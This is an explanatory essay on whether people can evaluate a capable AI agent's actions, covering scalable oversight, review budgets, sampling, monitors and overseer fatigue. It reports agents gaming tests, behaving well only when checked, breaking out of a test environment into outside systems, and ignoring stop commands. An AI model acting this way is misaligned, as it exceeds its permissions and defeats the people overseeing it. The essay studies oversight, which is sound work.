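# Can Humans Evaluate the Actions of a Very Capable AI Agent?

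## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It can send an e-mail, run a command or change a file itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the rest to the user. The people responsible for an agent therefore need a way to tell whether its actions are good, and to correct or stop it when they are not. Researchers call this work oversight, and since about 2016 they have asked whether people can still do it once AI systems become very capable.

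An *action* is one step of an agent that changes or could change something, such as a command, a message or a submitted code change. Before it acts, a modern agent usually writes out step-by-step text called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's actions, tool outputs and written reasoning on one task. The *overseer* is the person or group that judges the actions and can correct or stop the agent.

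Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its payment software that sometimes charges customers twice when a connection drops. The agent reads the code, runs tests, and after dozens of steps submits a 400-line change with a long reasoning trace. An overseer must then judge whether the change is good, useless or harmful. It is good if the double charges stop and nothing else breaks. It is useless if, for example, the agent only changed the test so that it no longer detects the double charge. It is harmful if the double charges stop but the new code also loses some refunds or lets outsiders into the customer records. Any of these versions could be 400 lines long, pass the company's tests and come with a trace that reads well.

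Reviews like this are already routine in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

### When the overseer judges

The effect of the overseer's verdict on the payment change depends on when it is given. During training, the agent learns from it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the outputs people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the training program then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the second. A mistaken verdict at this stage affects the agent's behavior well beyond the case being judged. If raters regularly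 mistake the useless fix for a good one, the agent learns that altering tests earns high ratings, and it may do the same in other work.

A person can also judge the change before it takes effect, and refuse it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers having agents that learn by trial and error check potentially unsafe steps with a human first. The paper notes that an agent may need to take too many such steps for people to keep up, or take them too fast for people to judge. The arrangement also works only if the agent can tell risky steps from those it can safely take alone, and has something harmless to do while it waits for an answer.

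The overseer can also audit the change after the fact. Once the new payment code has run for a month, the overseer can look at complaints, refunds and account balances instead of guessing at them. This evidence is far better, but it comes late. Although the company can repay a double charge, it cannot take back customer records that strangers have already copied. Someone who approves a change, or rates it in training, usually lacks this evidence and has to predict what the change would do.

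Some writers use separate terms for these activities. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational supervision before or during an event, "oversight" for what happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and "supervision" for both. By their definitions, approving the payment change is control and auditing it is oversight. Amodei and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, including during training and before an action, and work on AI safety has largely followed that usage.

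### Judging the output and judging the process

A person can evaluate the 400 lines by reading them or by asking what sort of system wrote them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, explains the difference in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output of a process has some property. The evaluation is *output-focused* to the extent that it examines the output, and *process-focused* to the extent that it examines the process. His example is checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate and up to date. Some readers can work through the book's claims, but most can only look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review behind it.

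For the payment change, output-focused evaluation means reading the code, running it, and trying inputs that might break it. Process-focused evaluation means looking at how the agent has behaved on earlier jobs, how its developer trained it, and whether it has ever hidden a flaw from a reviewer.

The two kinds of evidence depend on each other more than this division suggests. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a man's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the man is unlikely to be able to invent that much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove much less. Similarly, a manager's code review may be thorough enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but still miss a bug the employee has carefully hidden. The manager's checks are enough if there is also good reason to think the employee is hiding nothing. A clean-looking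 change therefore becomes weaker evidence as its author gets better at making bad changes look clean, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

Evaluations can go wrong in ways other than deliberate concealment, and Carlsmith lists several that can arise even when the AI is not working against its overseers. In sycophancy, the output plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluation. In reward hacking, the AI scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by altering the payment test, instead of doing the task as intended. In cluelessness, the evaluator can see the output but cannot tell what to think of it.

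Process evidence is easy to get for human colleagues, because a reviewer usually has reason to believe that a co-worker is at least trying to do the job. For an AI system, someone has to collect that evidence, and Carlsmith describes two sources. The first is the system's behaviour. If people can check answers to problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, see whether it does well at level 2, and draw a cautious inference about level 3. The second is the inside of the model, where researchers look for evidence of its aims. An AI that set out to mislead its overseers could make the behavioural evidence unreliable, and perhaps the internal evidence too.

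The reasoning trace is part of the agent's output, and the overseer reads it like any other text. But it is valuable for what it reveals about the agent's process, so it helps only if it describes what actually led to the action.

Researchers disagree about how far process evidence can stand in for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output "without comprehension is meaningless", and they propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, about how it works. In Carlsmith's view, people can have good reason to trust a result without following it, as readers of the string theory textbook do. But other physicists have followed the textbook, an advantage that an agent's code may lack.

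### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

Amodei and colleagues introduced the term "scalable oversight" in 2016 as one of five practical research problems (their abstract calls it "scalable supervision"). Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Inspecting every training example this way would take too long, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug does well on the quick checks but badly on the thorough inspection. Scalable oversight originally meant the problem of ensuring "safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function". As one approach, they suggested showing the agent its true reward on only a small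 fraction of its attempts and having it learn which quick checks predict that reward and when they stop being reliable.

On this definition people are able to judge the robot's work. They just cannot afford to do so often.

In posts from 2016, Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, described a different difficulty, which can arise even when the overseer has plenty of time and is smarter than the agent. The overseer reads the transcript of what the agent did and gives it a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes the agent towards transcripts that earn more. If the task is to draw an original picture, the agent might copy an existing one with a few modifications. The agent needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer may have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. Christiano argued that direct judgement works only if the overseer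 is better informed than the agent about what is good, and that the agent has an advantage here because the computation that produced an action is itself evidence about that action.

His remedy was to show the overseer how the agent arrived at the action, if necessary by training the agent to explain itself. He also saw a conflict in this remedy, because an agent trained to earn high ratings is rated lower whenever its explanation reveals a fault.

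*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) drops the earlier assumption that the overseer is smarter than the AI. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. It also describes scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Under this definition the limiting factor is the overseer's competence, whereas in 2016 it was the overseer's time.

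Since then, "scalable oversight" has come to refer less to the problem and more to one family of solutions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) described a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises with AI progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays constant. He expected RLHF to start failing about where the lines cross, and he used "scalable oversight" for the strategy of having AI help people evaluate what AI does. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, without mentioning people. A definition broad enough to cover the term's whole history would be "methods meant to let people, with their limited judgement, supervise systems that exceed them in skill or volume of work."

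Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

### The sceptical argument

Put together, these worries make an argument that people cannot evaluate the actions of a very capable agent. It has three premises.

1. The agent takes too many actions, too quickly, for people to judge each one.
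2. The agent's explanation of an action does not settle whether the action is good, because the explanation may misreport what led to the action, or because people may be unable to follow it.
3. People cannot foresee the consequences of the action well enough to judge it for themselves.

The conclusion is that people cannot tell the agent's good actions from its bad ones.

The premise about volume extends what Amodei and colleagues said about checking with a human. The premise about explanations builds on the problem Christiano described, in which an agent knows more about its own actions than its overseer does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the premise about consequences in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022).

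No single premise is enough to support the conclusion. If volume were the only problem, the payment company could pick a few changes at random each week and give an expert a full day to review each one. That would not catch every bad change, but it would show how common they are. If the overseer could both trust and follow the explanation, they could learn from the trace that the new code drops certain refunds, without having to foresee it. An overseer who could foresee what the 400 lines will do would not need the trace. So the argument holds only if explanation and foresight both fail on the same action.

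Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people have no other source of evidence. The premises leave out the agent's record on tasks that people can check, and help from anyone or anything else. Depending on how one fills this gap, the argument claims either that people cannot evaluate such actions at all, whatever help they get and however they organise the work, or only that they cannot evaluate them unaided or one by one. Bowman and colleagues start from something like the weaker claim, since their experiments require tasks at which unaided people fail, and then test whether those people do better with an AI's help.

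Leike's example shows how the weak reading can be true even if the strong one is false. People are bad at finding every bug in a large code base. But if another model points to a line and gives an input that makes it do the wrong thing, a person can check the claim much more easily than they could have found the bug. With such help, an overseer who could never have vetted the payment change alone might reject it for a good reason.

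Carlsmith gives an example that favours the strong reading. He imagines asking a giant team of average workers from an online task marketplace to evaluate new research in string theory. They seem badly placed to say whether the research is right, even if the work is divided into small parts or they hear a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. He suggests that human string theorists might be in the same position if the research came from a superhuman AI.

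Both readings therefore depend on how much more capable the agent is than its overseer, which "very capable" doesn't specify. Carlsmith asks only whether people can evaluate alignment research done at the level of the best human experts, which he considers substantially easier than evaluating superhuman work. The strong reading could be false for an agent that codes as well as the payment company's best engineer, but true for one whose work is as far beyond that engineer as string theory is beyond the marketplace workers.

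## How many actions people can afford to review

People may be unable to judge some actions at all. They could judge many others well if they had enough time, but there are too many to review. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew this distinction in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He thinks people discussing scalable oversight concentrate on actions that humans could never understand, and overlook what he considers the more central use of the techniques, which is to let humans judge actions in much less time.

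### Cannot judge and cannot afford to judge

A reader of the post asked what it would mean to understand a single action. The reply gave an example much like the payment change, in which an AI fixes a bug and submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code. The reviewer must be able to judge how good the submitted fix is, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

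The *oversight budget* per action is the amount of human labour a project uses to judge each action. It limits how subtle a flaw reviewers can find. Suppose the payment company has 100 hours of reviewers' time a day and its agents submit 200 changes. Each change then gets 30 minutes, which is enough to find a flaw that takes ten minutes to spot. If the agents submit 2,000 changes, each gets three minutes, and equally skilled reviewers will miss the same flaw.

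Shlegeris gives two reasons for focusing on cost. A project has to oversee many actions, so it will never spend close to its whole budget on one. He also expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models, which would have very large effects on the world without being much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected in an investigation that used all the project's resources, but very plausible that it would go undetected in the few minutes reviewers can spare.

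Shlegeris grants that for sufficiently subtle actions, it makes no practical difference whether people could judge them with unlimited money, because judging even one would take more than the project's whole budget. Some of the superhuman string theory that Carlsmith imagines may be like this. Shlegeris's argument that the limit is cost therefore depends on a forecast about which models will be dangerous, and it gets weaker as the gap in ability between agent and overseer widens.

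Even with the quality of judgement held fixed, oversight can be limited by *throughput*, the number of judgements people can make within their budget, and by *latency*, the delay before a judgement arrives. If a change takes an hour to understand, hiring ten more reviewers raises throughput but doesn't shorten that hour. Latency matters when people screen potentially catastrophic actions in advance, because the agents may sit idle until they get a decision. It also matters in online training, where a model keeps learning from its newest outputs and late judgements are less useful.

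Idle agents are already common at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic employees' Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. Some of that input was presumably instructions and answers to questions, so the figure doesn't measure safety review alone.

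Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each training example, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgements than they do today and spend much more on each. He compares the researchers' position to that of people who look for prompts that break a model's safeguards. These people can find such prompts, but each one takes a while, so they cannot quickly test every new version of the model. This approach helps only with training, because once the agent is at work, an action that nobody judged can still do damage.

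### Reading everything

Suppose a group of agents takes a million actions a second and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one. Ten million actions arrive in those ten seconds, so 10 million people have to be reviewing at any moment. A week has 168 hours and a full-time reviewer works 40 of them, so covering every hour takes 4.2 times as many people, or 42 million. The calculation assumes that the agents never pause, that reviewers take no breaks or holidays, and that nobody reviews an action twice. Ten seconds might be enough to judge a command that lists the files in a folder, but it is far too little for the 400-line payment change.

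Published volumes are smaller but still far more than people could read. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to figures it released in September and reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If each agent took one action every ten seconds, which is only a guess, ten-second reviews would need 30,000 people reading at once. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia. The same release covered more than a billion decisions by these agents. At ten seconds each, judging them would take about 2.8 million hours, or some 1,400 years of full-time work for one person.

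Even a single long task can take days to review. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and a common rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. A trajectory of a million tokens is then about 750,000 words. Reading it once at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose, takes 50 hours, not counting time to run the code or look anything up. Code converts into words at a different rate, and people read it more slowly than prose, but much of a trajectory may be test output or copies of files that a reviewer can skim.

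According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee at the company would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce in a day.

### What counts as one action

A company that hires a programmer reviews finished changes, and perhaps designs before the work starts, rather than every keystroke. A count of a million actions a second may therefore be a poor guide to how many decisions people need to review. For example, the payment agent took dozens of steps, but its overseer had one change to approve or refuse.

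Grouping steps saves time only if judging the group takes less time than judging its parts. If every thousand of the million actions a second make up one finished piece of work, reviewers have 1,000 pieces to judge each second. If each piece takes an hour, 3.6 million people must be reviewing at once instead of 10 million, which is still too many. If each takes a minute, the number falls to 60,000. The time saved therefore depends on how much easier the finished work is to check than the steps that led to it.

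Checking only the outcome is sometimes enough. The reader who questioned Shlegeris's post asked about an AI that turns left in a maze. The reply was that a person can ignore the turn and look at where the AI ended up, how long it took and what resources it used, because nobody cares about the particular choices and they very likely have no harmful side effects. That is harder to assume about a software agent. It could copy the customer records to an outside server while fixing the payment bug, and the finished 400 lines of code would show no sign of it.

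Judging steps one at a time has the opposite weakness, because steps that look innocent separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent can steal data by reading a password file, compressing a folder and opening a network connection, each of which can be innocent on its own. Anthropic had a version of this problem when it studied how customers use agents through its programming interface. It could analyse actions only in isolation, so it could not reconstruct the longer sequences they formed.

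Users seem to review larger units of work as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though approval fatigue could produce some of the same pattern. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*, Anthropic advises against making people approve every action because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety.

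According to the same article, people were involved in about 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only about 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding ways to exploit security flaws. If complex work also takes longer to judge, people are giving less oversight to the actions that need more.

### Checking a sample

Reviewers can reduce their workload most easily by checking only some of the actions. A random sample of 1% of actions has a 1% chance of including any particular harmful one. If the agent does the same harmful thing 300 times, the chance that the sample misses all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

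This holds if the reviewers sample each action independently and recognise the harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that they catch it at least once falls to about 78%. The agent must also be unable to tell which actions people will check, because otherwise it could behave well only on those.

Sampling thus finds repeated behavior but usually misses single events. The overseer will soon catch a coding agent that regularly weakens tests, and can then search for the other cases. But on average, 99 harmful actions go unexamined before the first one turns up in the sample. That may be tolerable for double charges, but not for leaks of customer records, because a single leak can do serious harm.

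Reviewing a sample can miss harmful actions when they are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions were harmful, a reviewer who checked 300 at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. So 300 clean reviews show only that fewer than 1% of actions are harmful, at the usual 95% confidence level. For agents that take 10 million actions a day, 1% is 100,000 harmful actions a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean reviews, or roughly four years of work for one person at ten seconds each.

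Reviewing even a small percentage of actions can require many people. At a million actions a second, one per cent is 10,000 actions a second. If each takes ten seconds to review, 100,000 people must be reviewing at any moment.

### Monitors and false alarms

An overseer can do better than a random sample by reviewing the actions more likely to cause trouble. Usually, an automatic monitor scans every action and sends suspicious ones to a person. That person's workload depends heavily on how often the monitor flags harmless actions, because almost all actions are harmless.

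If agents take 10 million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers receive 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking these alerts takes 833 hours, or the full eight-hour days of about 104 reviewers. If ten of the day's actions are harmful and the monitor flags all ten, about one alert in a thousand is real. A reviewer who checks 96 alerts a day would wait more than ten days, on average, to see a real one.

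Infobae reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked one decision in 47,000, and that a separate monitor, which examines certain records afterwards, flags one to two cases per thousand. At 10 million actions a day, the blocking rate would produce about 213 alerts and 18 hours of review daily. The later monitor's rate would produce 10,000 to 20,000 alerts and 833 to 1,667 hours of review, if its cases are comparable to single actions. An assumed flag rate of 0.1% is therefore realistic, at least for a monitor that flags cases broadly. Some of these flags are presumably correct, and Anthropic could use other software to sort them before a person reviews them.

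People could easily keep up with 213 alerts. But a monitor can have a low alert rate either because it is accurate or because it misses more harmful actions. To tell which, people need independent evidence of what it missed, such as a random sample of the actions it passed or harmful actions planted by testers.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Anthropic presented these numbers as part of a proposal that AI companies publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag behaviour. The time review takes is what Shlegeris calls latency. The proposal does not include how much harmful behaviour goes undetected, which is harder to measure and matters more.

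Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the choice of what to review as a problem of cost. An *oversight policy*, written π, is a rule for when a person steps in. R(π) is the share of cases that the agent and the people around it get right under that rule, and C(π) is the average cost per case, including human time. For a required reliability Y, their method looks for the policy that

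minimises C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y.

They select the policy on one set of cases and then test it on others.

In an audit of medical records, an agent must decide, for instance, whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state how confident it is. A policy then determines which verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. In a test of 16 agent systems and 750 cases, two systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

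That is a difference of 96 clinician reviews per thousand audits between two agents that look the same on a leaderboard. Chatrath and colleagues stress that an agent's error rate matters less for deployment than whether someone can identify the errors and send them to a person. The target of 76% is modest, though, and the method needs test cases with known answers, so it can set a review budget only for work that people already know how to judge. An agent's stated confidence would also be a poor guide if the agent meant to hide its mistakes.

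### A company where changes outgrew reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

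The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. The company handled the extra work mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

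The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, so these counts do not measure attention directly. But the counts are what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and spread their remaining time over more pull requests.

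Measures of quality barely changed. AI-written pull requests were merged at about the same rate as others, and the share of pull requests across the company that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after AI-written changes, developers did not follow them with bug fixes more often than with new features. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These measures are weak evidence that the unreviewed changes were good. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the company has relaxed or automated the decision to merge. People undo a change only when they notice something wrong with it. If the payment fix silently loses a few refunds, nobody will undo it until a customer complains or an accountant finds the gap. The share of changes that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals grows, as happened here. At the usage level of April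 2026, there were 1.4 times as many reversals per developer as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests. The measures also don't cover security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain, and the company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes.

The flat rates are consistent with two explanations. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, so that the company lost little by dropping it, or the damage may not have appeared yet. Experts could help settle which is right by reviewing a random sample of the changes that no person had read.

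He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so output probably rose more there than it would at most firms. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, cites a still larger increase reported by Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But more code means more to review, whether or not the research advances. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

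Automated review can take over some of reviewers' work and still increase their total workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. In the first month after adoption, these projects received substantially more pull requests than comparable projects without the tool, apparently because quicker feedback led contributors to submit more.

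Careless submissions add to the review load because they take almost no effort to produce. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% described careless AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as at least a minor issue, including 25.9% who called them a major problem. Reviewers have to spend some of their limited time on such a change just to find out that it isn't worth reviewing.

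### Searching the record afterwards

Overseers who cannot keep up with an agent's actions can store every trajectory and review it when something goes wrong. The largest public test of this so far followed an attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

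One person spending 30 seconds on each of 70,000 items would need 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read them all once. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack. A team can divide the items, but each member then sees only part of a conversation and may miss meaning that depends on how the parts connect.

Investigators have an advantage over someone who watches agents as they work. They know that a break-in happened, which systems it reached and when, so they can search for the relevant messages and trace the agents involved. An overseer watching the same messages arrive would have to recognise their importance without knowing these things. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

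The disclosure also gave other developers something to look for. Anthropic responded with a large review of the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). People could recognise these actions as harmful once they looked, but by then the models had already gained access.

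## How well people judge when they must approve many actions

A person can see every request an agent makes and click "approve" each time without judging any of them. Estimates of how many reviewers a company needs don't account for this, because they assume that anyone who looks at an action also judges it.

### What a reviewer needs

To judge the payment change, a reviewer needs evidence of what the new code does, enough time to study it, and the skill to spot a lost refund. They also need the authority to refuse the change, and their refusal has to stop it. If any of these is missing, the company gets little real review even though a person is involved.

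Users often lack the evidence they need to judge an action, even when an agent asks permission for each step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 incident reports, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request included too little information (some incidents involved both).

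*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that when a user refuses an action, agents typically look for another way to do the task. This is useful if the agent can finish the job without a sensitive file, but it is a problem if the user objected to what the agent was trying to do and not just to one command.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent started deleting them without it. She saw that this was wrong and sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly warns that an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

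*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own overreliance, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene, override or reverse them. Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't specify whether overseers should do this for single operations or for the outcome of the whole sequence.

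### Four ways that review goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Complacency* is checking less because the system has worked well so far. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. *Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening in the system they oversee, and people tend to lose it when they watch instead of taking part.

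Suppose the payment company's reviewer approves a change that loses refunds. If she had doubts about the refund code but decided that the agent probably knew better, that is automation bias, and it could happen on her first request of the day. If she skipped the refund code because the agent's last 50 changes were fine, she was complacent. If this was her 300th request of the day and she barely read it, the cause was approval fatigue, which a break would cure. But even if she were rested and sceptical, she could still approve the change because she didn't know that another agent had altered the refund system that morning.

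### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists studied these problems in industrial plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder.

Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

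Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

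It also requires context. Operators who ran a plant manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

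Her last point is the most relevant to very capable agents. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions by working them out independently. She wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, without a clear standard.

Better automation makes the problem worse, because an operator who rarely needs to step in gets less practice at doing so. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

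Unlike a chemical process, which keeps running while the operator thinks, a proposed code change can wait. The payment reviewer can spend an hour recovering the context if her employer allows it. But a developer who stops writing code loses practice just as the operator does. Supervising an agent that works directly on live systems is closer to running Bainbridge's plant in both respects.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

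Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise their conclusion as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of agents weakens the critical judgement, vigilance and expertise people need to oversee them.

The paper supports this with studies of how people use AI and other automation. Some found that users lost skills or became less vigilant. Others found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and that they trusted flattering models more. It also cites initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

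However, relying on AI to write essays is different from overseeing an agent. The evidence shows that heavy use of automation can weaken skills and that people often judge AI output badly. It is reasonable to infer, especially given Bainbridge's argument, that people who oversee agents for months would catch fewer bad actions, but none of this evidence tests that directly.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop in which tired overseers approve confident summaries without checking them. If developers count those approvals as successes in training, agents learn to write more confident, easily skimmed summaries, and overseers check even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not document a deployed agent that went through the whole loop.

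The paper answers three alternative views. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions while a complex plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second view is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can mislead, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer without the expertise. The third view is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the same fallible overseers.

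Their reply about adaptation is the least convincing, because only studies that follow overseers over time can show whether they get better or worse with experience. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt agents more often, but that finding doesn't show whether they stop more bad actions.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they oversee coding agents before, during and after a task. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

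Developers did much of their oversight before the agents started. They set limits, drafted plans with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched agents at work and relied mostly on reviewing the finished code. Several found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code to change something as small as a font size. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers also felt they had to review everything again, since the fix might have changed other parts of the code.

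To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, so that they could check the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut could let the bad payment change through. The plan might include a fix for double charges without mentioning refunds, and the tests might not cover refunds. A reviewer who skims the code would miss a flaw that shows up only when two distant parts of it interact. A reviewer who doesn't know the programming language has little basis for overruling the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked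 legit".

Developers used these shortcuts selectively. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious work, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. It makes sense to spend less time checking a demo than a payment system.

The interviews show that experienced developers take shortcuts, but they don't measure how many flaws get through as a result. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch them. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the one by Mitchell and colleagues, which cites the interviews as evidence, so the two papers are not independent.

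### What approval rates can show

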